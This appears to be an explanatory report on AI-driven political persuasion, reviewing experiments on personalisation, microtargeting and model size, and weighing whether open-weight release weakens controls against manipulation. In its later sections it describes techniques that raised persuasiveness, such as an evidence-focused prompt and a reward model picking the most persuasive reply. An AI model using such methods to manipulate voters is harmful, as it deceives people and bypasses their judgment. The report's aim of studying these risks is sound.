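# Targeted political persuasion by AI models, and whether open-weight release makes it harder to govern

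## Persuasion, targeting and open weights: the terms and the argument

Targeted political persuasion by AI is the use of language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change people's political views with messages or conversations tailored to each person. A campaign volunteer does much the same on a doorstep, one voter at a time, but a language model can hold thousands of these conversations at once, at little cost. Campaigns and covert influence operations (organised efforts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them) reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

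Some language models stay on a company's own computers, where the company can refuse a request or notice a suspicious pattern of use. Others are files that anyone can download, change and run in private. People often argue that publishing such files makes political manipulation at scale harder to govern. Several words in that argument have more than one meaning, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different things.

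### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Writers differ on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes a persuader, who offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject, from a manipulator, who deceives. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion and use "rational persuasion" for the part that works through evidence, sound reasons and open aims. The broader definition of persuasion, which includes manipulation, suits the experimental evidence better because a survey that records only a change of opinion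 cannot show which kind of influence produced it.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds problems with all of them.

A message might tell a voter that burglaries rose in two districts under the present mayor, but omit that they fell in the other nine. The claim is true and the voter can check it. Yet the trickery account treats paying too much attention to something of little relevance as an error, as well as believing something false, so a selection designed to produce that error would count as manipulation. But ordinary advocacy is also one-sided, and few people feel tricked by a leaflet with a party's name on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that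 exaggeration works best on someone who expects objective advice. The same burglary figures might therefore be fair from a declared opponent of the mayor and manipulative from a chatbot posing as a neutral guide. Akbulut and colleagues gave one-sided information to everyone in their experiments, including the comparison group, so they were not testing for slant alone.

A bot in a residents' discussion group might give accurate facts about a proposed dam while posing as a neighbour, when the construction company actually runs it. The residents can inspect its reasons but not its motives, and might discount the reasons if they knew the motives. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in an influential account, define manipulation as hidden influence. Here the company hides its intention but not its argument, and the philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects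 intentions other than the real ones. Concealment cannot fully explain manipulation, because nagging and peer pressure are open and still look manipulative. But the bot does fail the DeepMind researchers' test for rational persuasion, which requires transparent goals.

A message that falsely tells the mother of a diabetic child that a candidate will end insulin subsidies seems clearly manipulative, whether or not it was tailored to her fears, because almost every account treats deception as a form of manipulation. The case is harder if the candidate does plan to end the subsidies, since the mother then has good reason to be afraid and the message gives her a reason she can use. Graphic warnings about smoking also work partly through fear, and they are not obviously manipulative. The distinction seems to depend on whether the fear is in proportion to the facts, which is difficult to judge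 from the text alone.

Akbulut and colleagues add a distinction between harm in the process and harm in the outcome. A manipulator wrongs the target just by trying to bypass their judgment, so a lie that fails is still manipulation. Harm in the outcome depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change damages the target's interests. The difference between persuasion and manipulation also matters for testing. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same models rank differently on the two, partly because some of the more capable models decline manipulative tasks.

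### Microtargeting, personalisation and conversation

Microtargeting is choosing which people receive which political message based on data about them. Personalisation is fitting a message's wording or argument to what the sender knows about the recipient. A rent-control campaign is microtargeting if it sends the same leaflet only to tenants under 35, and personalising if it writes to every household in the city but discusses damp with one reader and eviction with another. Conversation is distinct from both, because a model can reply to people and argue with them without knowing anything about them beforehand.

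Researchers as well as journalists conflate these terms. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, write of models that might "microtarget" their arguments, but they tested personalisation. They gave the persuading system each participant's starting opinion and stated reasons for it, and in some versions nine further items such as age, education and party. They did not use personal traits to choose whom to approach.

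Conversation makes the distinction even less clear, because a model that answers a person's objection is already adapting its argument to them, even if it had no data about them beforehand. An experiment that compares personalised with unpersonalised conversations therefore measures what advance knowledge adds to a dialogue. The effect on a leaflet could be larger or smaller. A rule limiting the use of voter files would constrain microtargeting and much personalisation, but would have little effect on a chatbot that asks people what they think.

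Much of the public worry about tailored political messages goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on American campaigns. In 2018 newspapers reported that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of them without their consent, to build profiles of voters. The firm had advertised that it could fit political messages to people's personalities, and the affair convinced many people that whoever holds voters' data can influence how they vote.

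### How developers make and release a language model

A language model produces text a small piece at a time by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. In pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

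Post-training is further training, done after pre-training, to shape how the model behaves. Developers may train the model to imitate good examples, or reward some replies and penalise others. This stage shapes how the model responds to requests, including any tendency to refuse some of them. Post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training, and people other than the original developer can do it if they have the weights.

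They can also post-train for persuasion. One tool is a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, here by how much each should change the listener's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations whose effect on opinion they had measured. At each turn the talking model drafted at least a dozen replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The talking model's weights did not change, so any gain had to come from choosing better among replies it could already produce.

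A hosted model runs on its developer's or another provider's servers, so every request passes through the host's machines. People use it through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model's developer has published its trained weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A company may also host an open-weight model for paying customers, but people can still run it themselves. MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) lists Meta, the American start-up Reflection AI and the Chinese company Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models, among the current publishers of weights. Open-weight models vary widely in size. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* gives the newest Kimi model 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). That is far too large for any home computer, but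 many of the two million open models on the sharing site Hugging Face will run on a laptop.

People often call all of these "open-source", but most are not in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, has published one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The weights alone are not enough for this, so the developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers found that Pythia and OLMo, two models from research organisations, met the definition. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components or because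 of their licence terms. The security writer Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, thinks even this standard is too lax, because it lets developers keep training data secret. This dispute matters less for political persuasion than it might seem, because someone who wants to run a model privately and retrain it to argue needs the weights but doesn't need to know what text they were trained on.

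### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online and ask how much they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to receive a persuasive conversation or message, or to a control group that receives neither, and ask again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. If participants chose their own group, those already inclined to change their minds might be more likely to choose the treatment.

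Suppose a thousand people rate the statement "Drivers should pay to enter the city centre", and their average rating is 48. Half of them then talk to a model that argues for the charge, and their average rises to 57. The other half, the control group, have no such conversation, and their average rises to 49, perhaps because answering the question once made them think about it. The effect is 57 minus 49, or 8 percentage points.

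A percentage-point effect is the difference in average agreement between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. An effect of eight points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. It is not the share of votes changed, since someone whose agreement rises from 30 to 38 still opposes the charge.

To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers compare two groups who both talked to the model. Suppose half of these people got a personalised version and ended at 58, while the others ended at 56. The unpersonalised model moved people 7 points, and personalisation added 2. A press release could truthfully call the personalised model 29 per cent more persuasive (9 points against 7), so it helps to check whether a headline figure is in points or per cent.

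The measured effect also depends on the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had none. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read slanted information cards, so the measured effect is how much more effect the conversation had than the cards. A smaller number from the second design would not show that the model was less persuasive.

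### The argument in five premises

The argument's conclusion is that large-scale political manipulation is harder for governments, companies and election authorities to detect, trace or stop when capable models can be downloaded than it would be if those models were available only through a hosted service. The argument has five premises.

1. AI models change people's political views, and tailoring adds to the effect. For this to be true, people who have read or talked with a model must end up with different opinions from comparable people who have not, and a personalised version must beat an unpersonalised one. The two halves can come apart. If only the first held, the argument would lose its connection with personal data and keep the rest of its force.

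2. Open-weight models are good enough for it. They need not match the best hosted models. They do have to persuade well enough to be worth using, on equipment and with skills that a campaign, a contractor or a foreign intelligence service could get. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that post-training could turn even a small model, one that fits on a laptop, into a highly persuasive agent.

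3. People can produce and deliver this persuasion at scale, with real effects. Cheap text would not be enough to make this true. The messages must reach people who did not sign up for a study, and hold their attention for as long as the effect requires. Any change of opinion must then last, and show up in votes, donations or public debate.

4. Release removes controls that matter. A control point is a place in the production or delivery of a message where someone could detect or stop it, and the host of a model occupies one. Nobody can centrally monitor or moderate a downloaded model, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, and copies spread quickly and irreversibly. But for the loss to matter, hosts must in practice be catching or deterring a good deal of manipulation. Release must also give a manipulator something that hosted models and older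 tools do not already provide, an addition that policy writers call marginal risk.

5. Controls elsewhere do not make up the loss. A message from a downloaded model still has to travel through social networks, telephone companies, email services or advertising sellers, and arrive before a reader who may be sceptical. Election and data-protection law apply to whoever sends it. This premise requires that all of these together miss, or catch too late, enough of what a host would have stopped.

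The first three premises are about persuasion in general, but the conclusion is about manipulation. A model that changed minds using only accurate arguments, and openly named its sponsor, would satisfy all three premises without manipulating anyone. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the skills that make a model a good advocate are about as useful to a liar or a hidden sponsor.

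## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

On political questions, language models given personal data about a voter, such as their age, party and temperament, have mostly been little or no more persuasive than the same models without it. These comparisons directly test the second half of the first premise, that personal data makes a model more persuasive. Some of the best-known figures do not, because they compare a personalised model with a human.

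### The same model with and without personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested GPT-4, which they describe as the most powerful publicly available model at the time. They recruited 8,587 people and asked them about their demographics and politics. Their software inserted up to nine of these facts into GPT-4's prompt, and the model wrote a message of about 200 words on the spot. Some participants read a message tailored to their real attributes, others read one tailored to false attributes, and a third group read the model's best general case, written without personal data. A control group provided the baseline. The effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

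| Issue | Tailored correctly | Untailored | Tailored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages moved people slightly less than the untailored ones. This gap could easily be chance, since one at least as wide would appear in about 23% of such experiments even if tailoring made no difference. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of just under 1 point. A gain of several points is therefore unlikely, at least for GPT-4 used in this way, but a gain of half a point is quite possible. Using more personal attributes did not clearly help either. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from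 zero, and messages based on nine attributes did about as well as messages based on one.

The wrongly tailored messages had only half the effect of the untailored ones, and on NATO they had almost none. GPT-4 was evidently using the data, since false profiles made its messages less persuasive. This probably happened because an instruction to tailor leads the model to replace its best general argument with one it associates with a type of person. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that models may reduce the range of opinion within a group to a single stereotype. A reader who does not fit the stereotype then gets a weaker argument. Data about real voters is sometimes wrong or out of date, so a campaign that tailored its messages would be less persuasive with some recipients.

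In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position, using a single generic message, a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Every approach moved opinion, typically by 2.5 to 4 points, except the interview on immigration. The six-turn conversations were not clearly better than the generic message either. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, and probably somewhat smaller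 ones.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the central argument of each text, and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments in different words. Their experiment is therefore a good test of tailoring the presentation, but a weaker test of choosing different arguments for different people, as a skilled canvasser might.

### What "81 per cent higher odds" means

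Critics of these null results most often quote a figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People who faced GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than people who faced a human without it.

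That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information available to it. GPT-4 without personal data had 21.9 per cent higher odds than the human opponents, a difference that could be chance. The original article also stated that personalised GPT-4 significantly outperformed unpersonalised GPT-4. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that statement in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is 48.7 per cent higher odds with personal data than without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher. The two GPT-4 groups had only 150 people each, so the estimate is imprecise and is consistent with either a large benefit from personal data or almost none.

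Odds also make changes sound bigger than they are. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30 per cent chance gives odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose three groups, each of 1,000 people, debate a congestion charge, and everyone ends up at either 25 (disagree) or 75 (agree) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Opponent | People who agree afterwards | Odds of agreeing | Average agreement |
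|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 | 0.43 | 40.0 |
| Model without personal data | 430 | 0.75 | 46.5 |
| Model with personal data | 437 | 0.78 | 46.9 |

The personalised model has 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human does. Yet giving the model personal data persuaded only seven more people in a thousand and raised average agreement by less than half a point. These results could both be true of the same experiment, because the first compares the personalised model with a human and the second compares it with the same model without personal data.

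The example above uses invented numbers. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that personalised GPT-4 had an advantage over human opponents of 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models participants' opinions and traits in a much larger 2025 study, and found that personalisation added 0.43 points. In the example, a gain of that size would raise the odds by about 4 per cent. This is within Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval but far below their central estimate. The larger study's estimate of the gain deserves more weight.

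### Messages that seem persuasive and opinions that change

Psychologists have reported clearer benefits from matching messages to personality. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. They had OpenAI's models write short texts for a particular kind of person, such as an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and tested whether people of that kind preferred them. They did the same with appeals for climate action, written around moral values such as loyalty or fairness. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked fairly reliably for extraversion and openness to experience, but not at all for agreeableness.

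In most of these tests, though, the tailored message was compared with one written for a different sort of person. An extravert who prefers the advert written for extraverts may simply dislike the one written for introverts, and might have liked a generic advert just as much. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it matters more given the damage that wrong tailoring did in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Only the last study, with 297 people, compared personalised adverts with generic ones, and those adverts were for holidays and shoes. Participants who saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who saw a generic one. The differences for Nike trainers were too small to be sure of.

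Matz and colleagues also used a different measure, mostly asking people how persuasive they found a text or how much they would pay. A committed environmentalist can call a climate speech persuasive without changing their views. In a preregistered test with 320 people, matching the message to the person raised the ratings of both phone adverts and climate speeches, but had no clear effect on what people said they would spend or donate.

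The same difficulty affects the estimate in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) that political messages fitted to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. The estimate counts people as persuaded if their rating of the advert passes the midpoint of a five-point scale. It doesn't measure how many of them changed their opinion of a policy or their vote.

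People's ratings of a message can also be a poor guide to how they respond when they come across it. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, write adverts for articles in the *Guardian*. They ran the best adverts for one article on Meta's platforms in Britain. Some texts adapted their tone to men, women, younger or older adults, some added themes associated with the group, and others stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest it. None of the three approaches consistently got more likes, comments, shares or saves than an untailored text. Among people over 55, 14 per cent of those who saw the version with an adapted tone engaged with it, compared with 19 per cent for the untailored one. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults all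 said they preferred the untailored advert, although it had done no better with those groups when the adverts ran.

This setting was more realistic than a survey, but the experiment was less controlled. Meta's system chose which users within each group saw an advert, so the groups were not strictly comparable. The adverts were also non-political, and liking an advert does not show that someone changed their mind.

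Donations are a more demanding measure of persuasion. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short appeals for cancer charities and let them donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. A model or a human wrote each appeal, which was either generic, tailored to the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a contrasting profile. In the first experiment, with 658 people, wrong personalisation reduced donations. In the second, with 642, correct personalisation increased them. Some of that increase may be due to a change in the human writers, because in the second experiment ordinary Americans wrote the human-written personalised appeals for their own demographic group and so knew their audience at first hand. The first experiment's result is consistent with the findings on political messages, where tailoring based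 on a wrong guess about the reader worked less well than no tailoring.

### What the model knows about the person

A persuader learns little from a person's age, sex and party. A 50-year-old Republican woman might be a farmer worried about tariffs or a nurse worried about staffing, and those facts would help a persuader more than the first three. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), a review of the field, lists the source and type of personal information among the design choices that differ between experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that richer methods might succeed where theirs did not. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they deny having concluded that personalisation is ineffective and repeat that their result may be a lower bound.

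*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), an experiment outside politics, supports that caution. It asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance, regardless of the participant, and used the same underlying evidence with everyone. When it framed the arguments around a participant's values and demographics, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the advice as any more correct.

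Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found by contrast that tailoring can make a message less persuasive. Their 407 participants considered a flood barrier for an imaginary city, and GPT-5.4 argued against the budget that experts had recommended. In some conversations it explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. Tailoring or a warm tone alone made the assistant less persuasive, but a version with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

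Both experiments used questions on which few participants could have had a settled view, so that cannot explain why the results differed. The difference might instead come from how relevant the personal data was to the question. A cautious person has a reason to prefer a steady company, but a keen gardener has no special reason to oppose a flood barrier, even if the assistant uses gardening analogies. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and unpersonalised arguments in their debates, and suggested that any benefit came from the choice of points to raise. This explanation would also fit the results of Argyle and colleagues, whose tailored and generic messages made the same points. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested this explanation directly on a political issue.

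In a conversation, the model adapts to the person anyway, so knowing about them in advance may add little. Searching transcripts afterwards for what worked can also mislead researchers. According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which a chatbot personalised its answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference between the groups. Talkative or open-minded participants may have given the chatbot more information to use in personalising its answers, and might have been easier to persuade anyway.

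Signals from the body are a newer kind of data for tailoring messages. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put virtual-reality headsets on 24 people and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against opinions they held on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In half of the conversations, the model also received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it. During the first two of their four conversations, when participants did not know about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over all four conversations, opinions shifted an extra 0.57 points on a seven-point scale when the model had the measurements. That is about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 18.

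That would be a large gain if it held up, but with 24 participants it may not. The comparison is also flawed because when Wei and colleagues switched off the sensing, they removed the instruction to adapt as well as the data. The model asked noticeably fewer questions with sensing on, and a more assertive style might account for some of the effect. A better control would keep the instruction but give the model someone else's heartbeat. If the gain persisted, it would be the strongest sign so far that live personal data helps a persuader.

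### Whether small averages hide large effects on a few people

Defenders of the hyper-targeting claim reply that tailoring could have a large effect on a few people even if its average effect is small. If it moved 2 per cent of people by 20 points and left everyone else alone, the average gain would be only 0.4 points. For a political campaign, this differs from moving everyone by 0.4 points, because a voter who shifts by 20 points is much more likely to change sides. The few who were deceived could also be seriously harmed even if the election result stayed the same.

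The average effect of tailoring already includes any hidden group that responds well to it. Such a group makes tailoring more powerful than the average implies only if its gains are cancelling out losses among others. A sender who could tell the two groups apart would then tailor the message for the first and send the plain version to the second. This is possible in principle, since tailoring a message wrongly can clearly make it less persuasive.

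So far researchers have found few signs that tailoring works better on particular groups. Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial views on the issue and found that tailored and generic approaches generally did about equally well in each group. Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. Tailored messages did move people aged 46 or over more than younger people. But when six traits are tested, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and older people might have responded more to any message. These checks also could not detect a small group defined by something the researchers didn't ask about, such as a recent redundancy or an ill child.

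*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research on digital platforms concentrates on averages and neglects the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which social media advertising had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular groups differently. An advert that brings out one side's supporters and discourages the other's could change the result of an election without changing overall turnout. This is a good reason to look beyond averages, but the evidence concerns who received the advert and gives little support to the idea that rewording it for each person would achieve more.

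### Choosing what to show, and to whom

A campaign can use personal data to choose which of several finished adverts each voter sees, which issue to raise with them, or whether to contact them at all. This kind of selection could help the campaign even if personalised wording were useless.

The best evidence on choosing which message to show each person comes from a study of video adverts. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, showed more than 23,000 people adverts on immigration reform or a universal basic income and measured how their opinions changed. They used the results to train a statistical model to predict which advert would work best on whom, then compared its choices with the single advert that had done best overall, using over 5,000 new participants. Matching adverts to people on one characteristic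 could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone that best advert, MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Matching on more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The advantage varied a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

If the best single advert moved people by 2 points, a gain of 70 per cent would raise that to 3.4. This gain is larger than the one from GPT-4's tailored wording, probably because Tappin and colleagues had measured how different people responded to each advert, whereas GPT-4's wording was based on a description of the person. The result is also more impressive because the comparison was with the best single advert. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, also trained a model to match voters with adverts, in this case five attacks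 on Joe Biden, but gave the control group adverts at random. A campaign that has tested its adverts would not choose among them at random, so comparing matching with random choice can make it look more useful than it is.

Tappin and colleagues tested only the choice of which advert to show, whereas targeting is commonly said to work by finding the right people and the right issue. That broader claim is plausible, since a campaign that talks to tenants about rent and to farmers about water may do better than one that talks to both about defence, however well it words the message. But these experiments assigned each participant an issue, so the persuader could not look for a better one. Much of the traditional benefit of choosing whom to contact is the money saved on people who won't respond. AI reduces that saving by making it cheap to write to everyone. Selection would still matter where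 advertising space is expensive, or where the wrong audience might complain or respond with an attack of its own.

An advert's wording can also affect who sees it. In a further experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues left the targeting settings open, so Meta's system decided who saw each advert. Men made up 62.7 per cent of the audience for a picture with no text. When the researchers added text in language tailored to women, men's share fell to 54.4 per cent. But text in language tailored to people over 55 reduced that group's share of the audience, from 14.1 to 8.1 per cent.

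Anyone who downloads a model can use it to write as many versions of a message as they like, but tailored wording is the part of targeting with the weakest evidence behind it. Choosing which message to show to whom depends more on voter data, tests of how people respond, and access to a platform's advertising tools. Releasing a model's weights provides none of these, although a model can help infer people's traits from what they write. This considerably weakens the argument against release based on "hyper-targeted" persuasion, at least on present evidence.

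### The data that these experiments did not use

Apart from the bodily signals, nearly all the personal data in these studies came from questionnaires that participants had filled in just beforehand or for an earlier study. It was probably more accurate than what a campaign could buy, and much less detailed than what a large technology company holds. None of the experiments gave a model data on people's browsing, purchases or movements, or their friends' names and opinions. Only a covert experiment on Reddit used people's own posts. Matz and colleagues used personality profiles, but did not measure whether the messages changed political opinions. They also limited each message to a single trait, because ChatGPT tended to write a separate sentence for each trait when given a fuller profile. A newer model might combine traits better.

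The most valuable data for tailoring a message may be a record of how the person has responded before. A company whose assistant stores months of conversation could know which arguments a user accepted, which they mocked, and what was worrying them last week. Such a record is closer to the measured responses that made selection work for Tappin and colleagues than to a list of demographic facts. To test whether it makes an AI model more persuasive, researchers would need to follow the same people over repeated conversations and compare a model with access to the earlier conversations with one without it.

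## Can a small downloadable model persuade as well as a leading hosted one?

Personal data makes a political message only slightly more persuasive, so the second premise depends mainly on how well open-weight models persuade without it. Small open-weight models have come close to the best hosted models of their day in short written messages. They fell further behind in conversation, but researchers got one small enough for a laptop to match a version of GPT-4o by adding a second model that chose its replies. That second model was hosted, and its training data would be expensive to collect. A much larger open-weight model, which needs a server, did about as well without a second model.

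### Single messages

For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. They then asked 25,982 Americans for their opinions. Some had first read a model's message, some had read a human's, and a control group had read nothing.

A model of average size in this sample, with about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points. Persuasiveness rose by about 0.9 points with each doubling of the parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm), so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters gained as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. In direct comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and Meta's Llama-2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading hosted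 models at the time.

Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. The researchers scored each model on whether it wrote coherently, kept to the issue and argued for its assigned side. After they controlled for this score, size no longer clearly predicted persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it cannot prove that reliability was the cause. If it was, that would explain why the gains from size levelled off, since the leading models already had the maximum score. A model that can reliably write a clear page for its assigned side seems to get most of the effect a written message can have, and some 7-billion-parameter models could do this in 2024.

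### Conversations

Model size made more difference in conversation. The main evidence is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The experiments involved 42,357 different people; the reported total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the control group chatted to a model about something non-political, such as cats or working from home.

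A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, but this advantage may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, 3.17 of the conversation's original 8.80 points remained, compared with 3.00 of the message's 6.05. Both later figures are uncertain by a point or more, but they suggest that a sender who wants the effect to last a month loses little by using written messages, which small models are already good at writing.

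The first experiment gave open-weight models of very different sizes the same general training in conversation, then compared them. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.24 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Llama 3.1 8B moved them by 5.24 points, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama by 8.70, and GPT-4o by 8.43. So the largest downloadable model, with no training in persuasion, was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading hosted model.

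Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much various changes to a model or its instructions added.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Data about the person | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Training open-weight models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
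| A reward model choosing replies for open-weight models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| A reward model choosing replies for models with their developers' own post-training | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |

These gains come from different comparisons, so adding them up would not give the effect of making every change at once.

The figure for computing power averages two different groups of models. Among models with the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.83 points. Among models that their developers had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.32 points, which could easily be chance. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), which are probably much larger.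 Over all conditions in the third experiment, the two versions of GPT-4o were 3.50 points apart, more than the 3.19 points that the researchers' fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

This makes size less of a barrier for someone using an open-weight model, but it also means that a developer's private post-training methods can be an advantage. Users get some of that advantage when they download a model the developer has already post-trained. Alibaba publishes a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in both a raw version and one post-trained for chat. Alibaba's chat version shifted people's views by 8.68 points, compared with 6.26 for the raw version after the researchers gave it general conversational training.

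The easiest change in the table was to tell the model to use facts and evidence. The instruction is to lead with information the listener is unlikely to know, cite studies, and answer misconceptions with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues printed the full instruction, which only needs to be placed in the model's prompt. It did better than telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, two techniques that psychologists and canvassers favour, both did worse than that plain request.

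### How a reward model picks a reply

The result that people most often cite about small models came from the reward model, which scored the talking model's drafts to decide which one the participant saw. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, cut each one off at successive points, and trained the reward model to predict from each partial conversation how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. They also trained it on related predictions, such as what the person would write next, so it would learn general patterns instead of memorising the examples.

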